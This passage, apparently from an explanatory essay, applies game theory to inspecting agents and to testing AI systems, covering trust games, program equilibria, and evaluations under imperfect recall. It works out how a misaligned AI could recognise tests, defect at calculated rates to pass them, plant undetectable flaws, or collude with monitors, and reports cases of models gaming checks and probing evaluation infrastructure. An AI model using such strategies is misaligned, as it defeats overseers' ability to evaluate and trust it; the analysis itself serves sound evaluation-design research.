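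In one version of the trust game, Bob asks Alice for a loan of $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, each of them gains 20. If the robot defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the robot costs Alice 2. With pure-strategy simulation, the game works like the earlier one. Bob's robot defects 2% of the time and Alice simulates it 80% of the time. On average, Alice gains 17.6 and Bob gains 20.

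Now suppose Alice can learn only the probability x that the robot will cooperate. Trusting it earns her 20x − 100(1 − x) on average, which is positive when x is above 5/6. Bob wants x to be as low as possible while Alice still trusts the robot.

| Robot's chance of cooperating | Alice's average payoff if she simulates | Bob's average payoff if Alice simulates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 20 |
| 95% | 12 | 24 |
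| 90% | 6 | 28 |
| 83.3% (5/6) | −2 | 33.3 |
| 80% | −2, because she walks out | 0 |

If Alice simulates Bob's robot, he does best with one that cooperates with probability 5/6, or slightly more if she would walk out when trusting and walking out are equally good for her. If she trusts blindly, he also prefers this robot to any that cooperates more often, and if she walks out, his choice makes no difference. So he never sends a robot that cooperates more often than this. Alice can therefore expect to gain nothing by trusting his robot, and to lose 2 if she pays to simulate it first. Since she doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to limit how often his robot defects, and the only equilibrium outcome is that she walks out.

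Alice has already paid the fee of 2 when she decides whether to trust the robot, so she will accept any deal that is slightly better than leaving, even if it doesn't cover the fee. Bob designs his robot accordingly. The car owner in the previous section had the same problem when the only buyer could read her test report before naming a price.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation does not make both players better off in games where the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own. The result requires only that the robot never choose a reply when another would be better for both players. The trust game is one of these games because the robot's choice matters only once it has the money.

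Either Bob or Alice could remedy this directly. Bob could build a robot that uses no randomness, or only random numbers that Alice can reproduce, which brings back the earlier case. Or Alice could commit to simulating the robot and rejecting any that might steal. Bob would then send an honest one, and she would get 18. But this commitment is harder to keep than a promise to pay the programmer, because she would have to reject a robot that steals one time in a hundred, even though trusting it would earn her 18.8.

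Mixed-strategy simulation may itself be too optimistic a model, since it assumes that Alice learns the robot's exact probabilities, whereas a test run shows only one outcome. A robot that cooperates with probability 5/6 has a 16% chance of getting through ten independent runs without stealing, and one that steals 1% of the time has a 90% chance.

### Trusting by degrees

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can partly trust the robot. Suppose she can register the business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. This reduces what she and Bob earn if the robot cooperates, but also what the robot can steal if it defects. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. The columns now show Alice's three options, and her payoff is still listed first.

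| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partly | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust when

20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x),

which means that x must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. At exactly this level Bob averages 29.4 under full trust. If he made the robot any less honest, Alice would switch to partial trust, and the most he could then earn from a robot she was willing to accept is about 14.3. So he stops at 88.2%. Trusting such a robot earns Alice an average of 5.9, which is more than the fee.

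In equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always steals the other 8%. Alice simulates the robot 31% of the time, then trusts it fully if it is the first kind and walks out if it is the second. The rest of the time, she gives partial trust without simulating. On average, she gets 3.4 and Bob gets 17.2. This kind of equilibrium exists for any simulation fee up to about 4.8. Alice is far worse off than when she could foresee the robot's every action, but both of them are better off than if she walked out.

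Lending Bob half the money would not have the same effect, because it would halve both her gain and her loss. She would lend it only to robots she was also willing to trust fully. Partial trust makes a difference because it offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust (10 against 25, compared with 20 against 100). Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that simulation helps in a general class of such games if some form of partial trust has a better ratio than full trust and Bob earns enough from full trust to want to keep it.

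Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when the two sides must agree on one of several joint projects, each of which requires trust. If they favour different projects, Alice can simulate the robot to learn which one it will choose and how far to trust it.

### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two traders earn 3 each if both send sound goods and 1 each if both cheat. Simulation by one side does not help them, because cheating is a trader's best reply whatever she learns about her partner's plans. Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that the two could cooperate even in a single trade if each acted through a program that could read the other's.

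Tennenholtz relied on the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose each trader submits a program that sends sound goods if the other trader's program is identical to it and shoddy goods otherwise. If both submit this program, both earn 3. If one trader submits anything else, the other's program sends shoddy goods, so the trader who deviated earns at most 1. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

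He also proved a folk theorem, showing that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Such theorems normally require repeated play, because players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here the programs detect a deviation in each other's text and punish it at once. As in repeated games, there are many equilibria besides the good one, including two programs that always cheat.

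An exact match is hard to achieve in practice. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who studies these games, said that one extra space would break the scheme. So would writing the same rule in a different order, as "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Looking for less exact signs that a program will cooperate is also risky. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which programs searched each other for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained the words but defected anyway.

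Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how its text is written. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each layer has a 5% chance of cooperating without running another simulation, so the chain ends after 20 layers on average. The last layer cooperates and each of the others copies the one below, so both programs always cooperate. A trader whose program always cheats earns an average of only 1.2 against Oesterheld's program. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round.

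Another approach uses proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program that defects unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and co-authors showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each must prove that the other will find a proof. Duclaux and colleagues have now formalized the theory so that a computer checks every step. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that the two approaches can also work together, which matters if the two sides write their programs independently.

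Simulation is harder to use with more than two players. If each of three programs simulates the other two and the chance of stopping is small, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so their number grows without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve much of this problem with programs that share a source of random numbers, and prove a folk theorem for them. They also show that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

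Oesterheld thinks program games could come to literally describe some dealings between AI systems. For instance, a charity that used an AI system to allocate its money could publish that system's code for other donors' systems to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote the programs in Python, and each program received its opponent's code before play. The models produced programs that analysed this code and adapted to it.

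### Players who may give themselves away

People may notice that someone's plans have changed, even though they cannot read each other's source code. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) imagine two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm r, and being sued costs it p, which is larger. Normally, each would sue regardless of what the other did. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion leaks with probability ε. If a firm believes that its rival would respond to a leak by suing, deciding to sue changes its average payoff by r − εp, so it holds back if εp is greater than r. For example, when suing gains 1 and being sued costs 10, the firm holds back if the risk of a leak is above 10%.

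Ordinary game theory assumes that when one player considers a different strategy, the others' strategies stay the same. Halpern and Pass instead let each player hold beliefs about how the others would respond to the change. They then ask which strategies are possible if everyone is rational, expects the others to remain rational even after such a change, expects them to expect the same, and so on. The possible strategies are those left after repeatedly removing any strategy whose best result is worse than another's worst result. Honesty remains possible in the traders' game because an honest trader may earn 3 and a cheat may earn only 1.

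That makes cooperation possible but not likely, because it depends on what the firms believe, and the theory doesn't explain where those beliefs come from. The rival must also learn of the leak while it can still change its decision. Halpern and Pass chose not to model each leak separately, because a response to a leak could itself leak, and so on without limit.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the idea to explain why people in experiments cooperate when cheating would earn them more money. Someone who thinks guilt might show on her face has a selfish reason to be honest. This explanation resembles Frank's account of blushing, but it requires only that she believes others might notice, even if they rarely do.

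### Where the premises differ

| | Simulation games | Program games | Translucent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can look** | One side | Both sides | Both sides |
| **What they can learn** | The agent's action or its probabilities | The other side's whole program | Sometimes, that the other side has changed its plan |
| **Cost of looking** | A fixed price each time | Usually none | None |
| **How a player responds** | With the best reply to what she learned | As her program prescribes | As the other player believes she would |

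The last row shows why program games can sustain honest trade when one-sided simulation cannot. A trader who simulates her partner can still cheat once she knows that he is honest. A program fixes a trader's response in advance and lets the other trader see it, so it combines inspection with commitment. Halpern and Pass don't assume this shared knowledge of each other's plans and rely on beliefs instead.

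The cost of simulation matters in program games too. Suppose each trader had to pay a little to simulate the other's program. One of them could save that money by submitting a program that always sends sound goods, since Oesterheld's program would still cooperate with it. But a trader whose program never checks the other is easy to cheat, so the cooperative equilibrium would break down. Tennenholtz's program is fragile in other ways but doesn't have this weakness, because it cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own, so a trader who removed the check would lose the other's cooperation.

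Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have neither full access to each other's code nor none at all, but partial information, such as which family of AI models the other belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when the more successful programs spread through a population. They treat this as a warning, because cooperation in their model stands for collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Someone who uses one AI system to monitor another may therefore want to limit what the two can find out about each other.

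## Tests that cannot be told from the real thing

Running a copy of an agent is useful only if the copy behaves as the agent later will. An AI system that works out it is being tested may behave well until the test is over. An evaluator can try to prevent this by making the test look exactly like real use and wiping the system's memory between tests. The system then has what game theorists call imperfect recall, meaning it can't remember or tell which stage of the game it is in.

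### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

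The driver can't plan to take only the second exit, because he has to treat both exits the same way. Always turning off gives him 0, and never turning off gives him 1. But if he turns off with probability x at each exit, his average payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)². Tossing a coin gives him 1.25, and the best probability, 1/3, gives him 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, a form of imperfect recall in which someone may face the same choice twice without noticing. They show that lone decision-makers can gain by randomising only if they are absentminded.

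The same payoffs can apply to testing a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its users. The first exit is a test and the second is real use. If the AI defects in the test, the evaluator rejects it and it gets 0. If it complies in the test and defects in use, it gets 4, and if it complies both times, it gets 1. Because it can't tell the test from real use, it does best, like the driver, to defect with probability 1/3 each time. The evaluator therefore catches it a third of the time, and an AI that passes the test still complies in use two thirds of the time.

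An evaluator can easily keep software from remembering earlier tests by starting each test from the same saved copy, but making a test look real is much harder.

### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example. A company has built a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one may defect by planting a security flaw. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no flaw. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

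A strategic misaligned assistant would choose how often to defect with the tests in mind. If the company naively assumed that it defects on 1% of tasks whatever the company does, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The company could then be almost certain that an assistant that passed was aligned. But this calculation treats the assistant's behaviour as fixed, as Tsebelis's speeding drivers treated that of the police.

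If it can recognise every test, it will comply 1,000 times and then defect 10,000 times. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has to choose a single probability p of defecting on any task. Suppose that in real use it gets 1 each time it defects and u each time it complies, and that it gets nothing if the company rejects it. Its average payoff is

10,000 × (1 − p)^1000 × [p + (1 − p)u],

where the middle factor is its chance of passing. If it gains nothing from complying, so that u = 0, it does best to defect with probability 1/1,001. It then passes about 37% of the time, and if it passes, it defects about ten times in 10,000 uses.

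| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Flaws planted if released | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects on 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| Can't recognise tests and picks its best rate | 37% | 10 | 27% |

Increasing the number of tests from 1,000 to 10,000 would lead the assistant in the last row to plant only about one flaw, but it would still pass about 37% of the time.

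The assistant may also gain a little from complying in real use. Suppose complying is worth u to it and defecting is worth 1. If it raises its probability of defecting, p, from zero to a tiny ε, it gains ε(1 − u) per use. But its chance of passing falls by about 1,000ε, which loses it 1,000εu per use. Defecting therefore benefits it only if 1 − u exceeds 1,000u, which means u is below 1/1,001. If complying is worth at least a thousandth as much to it as defecting, it never defects, and the company never finds out that it is misaligned.

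At the other extreme, the assistant may dislike complying so much that it would rather not be used at all than comply every time.

| Value of complying once, if defecting is worth 1 | Chance of defecting on each task | Chance of passing | Flaws planted if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
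| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 |

The assistants most opposed to complying do the most damage if released, but they almost never pass the tests. After accounting for the chance of rejection, the worst case is the middle row, with an average of 3.7 flaws. The assistant in that row gains nothing from complying, so it defects at the rate that maximises the average number of flaws it plants. No misaligned assistant can exceed that average, whatever it wants and however badly it reasons, provided that it defects at the same rate in tests and in real use.

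### Catching a misaligned AI or restraining it

The company in this example rejects any assistant that defects in a test, but a more tolerant rule can sometimes do better. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) show when this happens, using a model they call the deceptive alignment game. In this game, an AI takes some number of tests and, if the evaluator releases it, performs one real task. Each time, it chooses between a good action and a bad one, but only the real task affects payoffs.

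| | Good action in use | Bad action in use | AI not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator** | G | −1 | 0 |
| **Misaligned AI** | −1 | R | 0 |

An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the evaluator, so it always takes the good action. A misaligned AI would rather not be released than always take the good action, which makes it like the assistants in the last two rows of the table above.

Suppose a misaligned AI takes the good action with probability γ. Releasing it benefits the evaluator if γ is above 1/(G + 1), and benefits the AI if γ is below R/(R + 1). Both can benefit only if R is greater than 1/G. If R is lower than that, the evaluator can do no better than to screen out every misaligned AI, but if R is higher, she can do better by releasing those that take the good action often enough.

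Suppose G and R are both 2 and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If the evaluator releases it without testing, a misaligned AI takes the bad action, and she gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. If she could screen perfectly, she would release only aligned AIs and get 1. But a misaligned AI is willing to take the good action up to two thirds of the time. If it did so two thirds of the time, it would be worth 1 to her on average, so she could get as much as 1.5 by releasing both types.

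Chen and colleagues' first proposition is that an evaluator can get as close as she likes to the better of these two outcomes if she can commit to a testing rule and run enough tests that the AI can't recognise as tests. To screen, she rejects the AI after a single bad action. With ten tests, a misaligned AI's best strategy is then to take the good action 61% of the time, so it passes all ten only 0.7% of the time.

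To discipline the AI instead, the evaluator sets a pass mark. With 1,000 tests and a pass mark of 60%, a misaligned AI does best to take the good action about 61.5% of the time, which gives it about a five-in-six chance of passing. Her payoff is then about 1.35. With more tests, luck matters less and she can move the pass mark closer to two thirds, so her payoff approaches 1.5.

The pass mark works only if the evaluator can commit to it. Suppose a misaligned AI fails by taking the good action in only 550 of the 1,000 tests. Releasing it would still benefit her, and if the AI expects her to release it anyway, it has less reason to behave well. According to the second proposition, an evaluator who can't commit gets no more than she would from perfect screening, which is a payoff of 1 in this example. If misaligned AIs behaved well more than a third of the time, she would release them whatever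 the tests showed, and they would then stop behaving well.

In the example, she can get that 1 with a single test. She releases the AI only if it passes, and a misaligned AI takes the good action a third of the time in both the test and real use. The misaligned AIs that pass do her as much good as harm on average, so all her gain comes from the aligned ones. When R is at most 1/G, she needs many tests to come close to perfect screening, but she doesn't need to commit, because she then has no wish to release an AI that has taken a bad action in a test.

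### A random number of tests

An evaluator who can't make the AI forget earlier tests can still keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. The AI then knows how many tasks it has done, but not whether the next one is real. In their fourth proposition, Chen and colleagues state that if the evaluator can commit to a strategy in advance, this works as well in the long run as imperfect recall.

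To screen out a misaligned AI, the evaluator can choose the number of tests at random from 0 to 99, with each number equally likely. Taking the good action at first doesn't improve the AI's chance of taking the bad action in the real task, and the real task may come while it is still waiting. The AI therefore takes the bad action immediately, and the evaluator catches it unless she has drawn zero tests, which happens 1% of the time.

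The evaluator can discipline the AI by making later dates for the real task more likely than earlier ones. Suppose there are at most nine tests, and each possible date is 1.5 times as likely as the one before. When R is 2, a misaligned AI gains nothing by taking the bad action before the tenth task. The tenth task is the real one 34% of the time, so the AI takes the good action in real use the other 66% of the time. The evaluator gets 1.49, more than she got from 1,000 tests with a pass mark of 60%.

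Without commitment, these tests are worthless, according to the fifth proposition. In the screening scheme, the evaluator must release an untested AI if she draws zero tests. If she is too suspicious to do that, the AI knows the first task must be a test, so it takes the good action. She learns nothing when it passes, because an aligned AI would have passed too. She is then just as unwilling to release the AI after one test, so the second task can't be real either, and the same reasoning applies to every later task. So she does no better than if she decided without tests. In the example, she gets 0.5 by releasing the AI. If she thought it 80% likely to be misaligned, she would reject it and get 0.

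With imperfect recall, the evaluator needs to make only a much weaker commitment. At most, she has to reject an AI that would have been good enough to use, and she never has to release an untested one.

The table shows the most the evaluator can get, or approach with many tests, when G = R = 2 and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

| What the AI can tell | Evaluator can commit | Evaluator can't commit |
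|---|---|---|
| Recognises every test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remembers earlier tasks, but the number of tests is random | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Can't remember earlier tasks or recognise tests | 1.5 | 1 |

If a misaligned AI would rather take the good action than not be released, the evaluator can get 2 in both of the lower rows, with or without commitment. The AI would then lose enough from rejection that she can make it behave well almost all the time, as with the coding assistant that gains a little from complying.

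### How close tests come to real use

According to the third proposition, the evaluator can screen out nearly every misaligned AI even if the AI notices some clues, as long as each clue it might see also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. A misaligned AI has to take the bad action fairly often after at least one kind of clue, because otherwise it would be better off not being released. With enough tests, that clue comes up so many times that the evaluator catches the AI.

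A misaligned AI may need to distinguish tests from real tasks very reliably to have a good chance of passing. Suppose that in the example, a detail appears in every real task but in only 1% of tests. In 1,000 tests, the AI sees the detail about ten times, and a misaligned AI passes only 1.3% of the time. If the detail appears in only one test in a thousand, the misaligned AI does best to take the bad action whenever it sees the detail, and it passes 37% of the time.

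Ordinary safety tests are far less realistic than this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The researchers then built more realistic tests by having the model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. The share of these it labelled as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

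Realistic tests are harder to build when an AI uses tools, because giving an untested system access to real files and websites could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. A third model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same coding task and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitator could consult the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Random guessing would pick it 50% of the time. Tests built from old conversations may not show what a model will do with abilities its predecessors lacked. They can also miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a million.

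Tests built around invented scenarios remain easier to spot. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which one AI model tests another by playing the user and the tools. They had the auditing model draft several versions of each step and revise them using feedback from a copy of the tested model. They then showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asked which looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 26% of the time, up from 10% without the revisions. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 2% to 7%, and for GPT-5.5 from 1% to 6%.

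These figures probably overstate the problem, because a model that can tell the two apart when asked may not do so unprompted. Realism still affected what the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse blunt requests to do harm, but in the more realistic audits it more often went along with harm hidden in routine work.

An AI's suspicion that it is being tested spoils the test only when it comes from a difference between the test and real use. If the task itself looks artificial, the AI will be equally suspicious when a real user sets it, so its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment by taking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of a coding assistant and rerunning them in a test environment.

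Evaluators can also try to change the AI instead of the test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained two open-weight language models to ignore cues that distinguish tests from real use. The training reduced several kinds of misbehaviour that depended on such cues, without making the models measurably less useful. But in some cases the cue could still be read from the model's internal activity, and more training pressure sometimes brought the misbehaviour back.

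### How a forgetful agent plans

Chen and colleagues also assume that the AI acts at each step as it would have planned to at the start. The driver shows why this isn't obvious. If he follows his plan of turning off at each exit with probability 1/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two thirds of his trips. So whenever he is at an exit, there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If he now reconsiders his plan for this exit and any later one, turning off with probability 2/3 looks best, even though he has learned nothing new, since he always knew that he would reach an exit. Following the new plan from the start would lower his average payoff from 4/3 to 1.

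In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver can choose only what to do there, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he turns off a third of the time at the other exit, turning off and driving on at this one both give him an average payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein reply to several such responses in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) and report that most also arrive at one third. But in an approach described by Bart Lipman, the driver assumes that his current decision will also apply at later exits, and the only stable plan is to turn off with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that there is a single correct answer.

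An AI that reasoned in Lipman's way would defect more often than the theory predicts. In the version with one test and one real task, it would pass the test 44% of the time instead of 67%, but would be more likely to defect if it passed. The ceiling of 3.7 flaws in the coding example would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how the assistant chooses its defection rate.

Even an AI that wants to follow the best plan may not find it. The examples here need only a little calculus, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In their experiments, a leading commercial solver could handle only tiny problems. Other methods were much faster, but they search for plans that small changes can't improve, and such plans may be much worse than the best one.

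### What the theorems leave out

The theorems also assume that the evaluator notices every bad action in a test, but an AI that could do harm unnoticed would choose to do that kind of harm instead. Chen and colleagues point out that a mathematical proof is easy to check, while long-term plans are hard to check and to simulate. Their scheme may therefore be least suited to the most valuable tasks.

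The AI must also have something to lose if the evaluator rejects it. If it expects her to try another AI with similar goals next, it loses less from rejection, so it will be less careful to behave well. Other approaches don't rely on tests. *Friend or Foe* (2025), for instance, studies how controlling the information and freedom a misaligned AI gets can limit the harm it does.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against mistaking results about a model for results about the world. In the coding example, the company can make the harm as small as it likes by running enough tests, but a real company might not be able to. If the assistant sees something in one real use out of every thousand that could never appear in a test, it could comply everywhere else, pass any number of tests, and still plant about ten flaws in 10,000 uses.

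## Tests that can be recognised or manipulated

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the American limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. According to the notice of violation that the EPA sent the company in September 2015, the engine software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time and the air pressure to detect when a car was on a test stand, and then turned the emission controls fully on. More laboratory tests would therefore have produced more passing results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first sign of the excess emissions by measuring the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads.

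Kovařík and colleagues list similar cases. Some smartphones speed up when they run a common performance benchmark. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges when tested, but a later software update made them reject those cartridges, starting several months after the update.

A good result can also mislead when nobody recognises the test.

| What the evaluated party does | Example | What helps |
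|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test and behaves differently elsewhere | Volkswagen's cars | Tests that resemble real use, or measurements taken during it |
| Does well on what the test measures and neglects the rest | A teacher who drills pupils for the exam | Broader measures, or weaker rewards for the measured part |
| Alters the result | An auditor in Gujarat who writes down a legal reading for a dirty plant | Independent repeat measurements, or a test designed with faking in mind |

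A perfectly disguised test would have caught Volkswagen, but it would make no difference to the teacher, who behaves the same way every day.

### Working to the measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the teacher's problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work 30 hours a week, split equally between arithmetic, which the exam covers, and reasoning, which it doesn't. A bonus for exam results persuades her to work 40 hours, but she spends them all on arithmetic because each hour spent on reasoning would cost her some of the bonus. If pupils need both, the school has paid more for a worse education. A fixed salary can therefore be the best contract even when the school can measure one task perfectly.

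The argument assumes that the teacher does useful work without a bonus and that the two tasks compete for her time. If good arithmetic lessons also improved reasoning, the bonus would do less harm.

Training rewards whatever the developer can score, so AI systems can learn to score well without doing what the developer intended. Kovařík and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgements of its attempts to grasp an object. It learned to look as if it was grasping the object. The security start-up Gray Swan now measures how often AI agents pass a check without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers had rates above 10%.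 Even at the 0.8% rate, an agent that had 100 such chances a day would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

### Designing a test for people who fake

In *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta ask what an evaluator should do when the other party can secretly alter what a test measures, at a cost. Suppose the true cleanliness of 100 car models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants to approve those above 50. Approval is worth 100 to a car's maker and faking costs 5 for each point added to the score, so no maker will fake more than 20 points.

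If the pass mark is 50, makers of models between 30 and 50 fake a score of 50, and the regulator approves 20 dirty models. A pass mark of 70 prevents this because faking a 70 would cost the makers of dirty models more than approval is worth. However, makers of models between 50 and 70 then have to fake their scores, which wastes their money. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best tests rely on this kind of faking by parties that meet the real standard.

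Sometimes the regulator can't raise the pass mark far enough to stop dirty models from being passed off as clean. Suppose the test can't distinguish between scores above 60. With a pass mark of 60, the makers of ten dirty models still fake. The regulator can reduce this faking by approving some lower scores at random. The maker of a model whose true score is 48 would spend 60 to reach the pass mark, for a net gain of 40. If the regulator approves a score of 48 with a 40% chance, the maker gains as much on average without faking, and a slightly higher chance makes honesty the better choice. If the chance rises from zero at a score of 40 to one half just below 50, the regulator approves about 2.5 dirty models on average instead of ten. Makers of models just above 50 still fake a 60, because only that score guarantees approval.

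This works only if it costs a maker more to inflate its score further. Volkswagen's software had the same effect on test results as faking them, but once written, it cost almost nothing to use in another car. A maker that can reach any score for free can meet any pass mark, so the evaluator has to detect the trick some other way. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best available test is better when faking might be detected, because the evaluator can use the chance of detection to make faking more costly.

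Some AI systems have tried to interfere with the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute describes a cyber-security test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to gain access to the institute's evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

### When an AI sometimes knows for certain

Tests and real use can be hard to tell apart most of the time but still be recognisable occasionally. Chen and colleagues study an AI that finds proof it is being tested in a share p of tests, and proof that the task is real in a share q of real tasks. Otherwise, it learns nothing about which it is facing. It doesn't remember earlier tasks, and the evaluator rejects it after a single bad action.

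A misaligned AI that has proof takes the good action in a test and the bad one in real use. Its choice is harder when it sees nothing. Take the AI from the earlier example, which gets 2 from a bad action in real use, −1 from a good one and 0 if the evaluator rejects it. If there are N tests and it sees nothing, it does best to take the good action with probability

(N / (N + 1)) × (2/3) / (1 − q) − (1 / (N + 1)) × p / (1 − p),

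or with probability 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. The table shows how often it then passes every test.

| What gives the situation away | 1 test | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 0.7% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Proof in 30% of real tasks | 48% | 24% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| Proof in 40% of real tasks | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proof in 90% of tests | 90% | 35% | 1.2% | Almost 0 |
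| Proof in 99% of tests | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1.3% |

When 40% of real tasks contain proof that they are real, the AI can take the bad action only when it sees that proof and still do better than if it were rejected, because being released gives it 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average. Seeing no proof also suggests that it is in a test, because real tasks often contain proof. With nine or more tests, it always takes the good action unless it has proof of real use, so a million tests would reveal no more than nine would. Once released, it takes the bad action 40% of the time.

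The turning point comes when one in three real tasks can be recognised as real. At that rate, the AI gains nothing on average by waiting for proof. An AI that dislikes the good action less can wait for rarer proof, as the coding assistant could when only one real use in a thousand was recognisable.

More tests do help if the AI can sometimes tell that it is being tested but can never tell that it is in real use, because any test it fails to recognise can still catch it. If it recognises 99% of tests instead of 90%, the evaluator needs about ten times as many to catch it as often. Recognisable tests are therefore mostly a waste of money in this model. Recognisable real use does more damage, because the evaluator can't make up for it with more tests.

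### Harm that looks like good work

More tests also don't help against harm that the evaluator can't tell from good work. Kovařík and colleagues give the misaligned coding assistant a third option, called pretending, in which it does whichever harm suits it best among those the evaluator would never notice. Pretending is better for the assistant than complying and just as safe, so it never complies.

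The assistant may still plant obvious flaws if they are worth much more to it than subtle ones. With 1,000 tests, a subtle flaw must be worth less than about a thousandth of an obvious one, the same threshold as for complying. Suppose an obvious flaw is worth 1 to the assistant and a subtle one 0.002. It then plants subtle flaws in all 10,000 uses, for a total of 20. If it planted obvious flaws at its best rate, it would get only about 10 if released, and would pass the tests only 37% of the time.

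Javanese officials who expected an audit gave more jobs to their relatives. In such cases, examining each piece of work more closely is more useful than running more tests. A security expert who reads 50 programs line by line may find flaws that 10,000 automated tests miss.

Honest mistakes also make a misaligned AI harder to detect. If an aligned assistant accidentally writes insecure code once in every 1,000 tasks, it also passes 1,000 tests only 37% of the time. The company then can't use a pass to distinguish an aligned assistant from a misaligned one. If the company tolerates a few flaws to avoid rejecting aligned assistants, a misaligned one can plant a few without being rejected.

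### How well AI systems recognise tests

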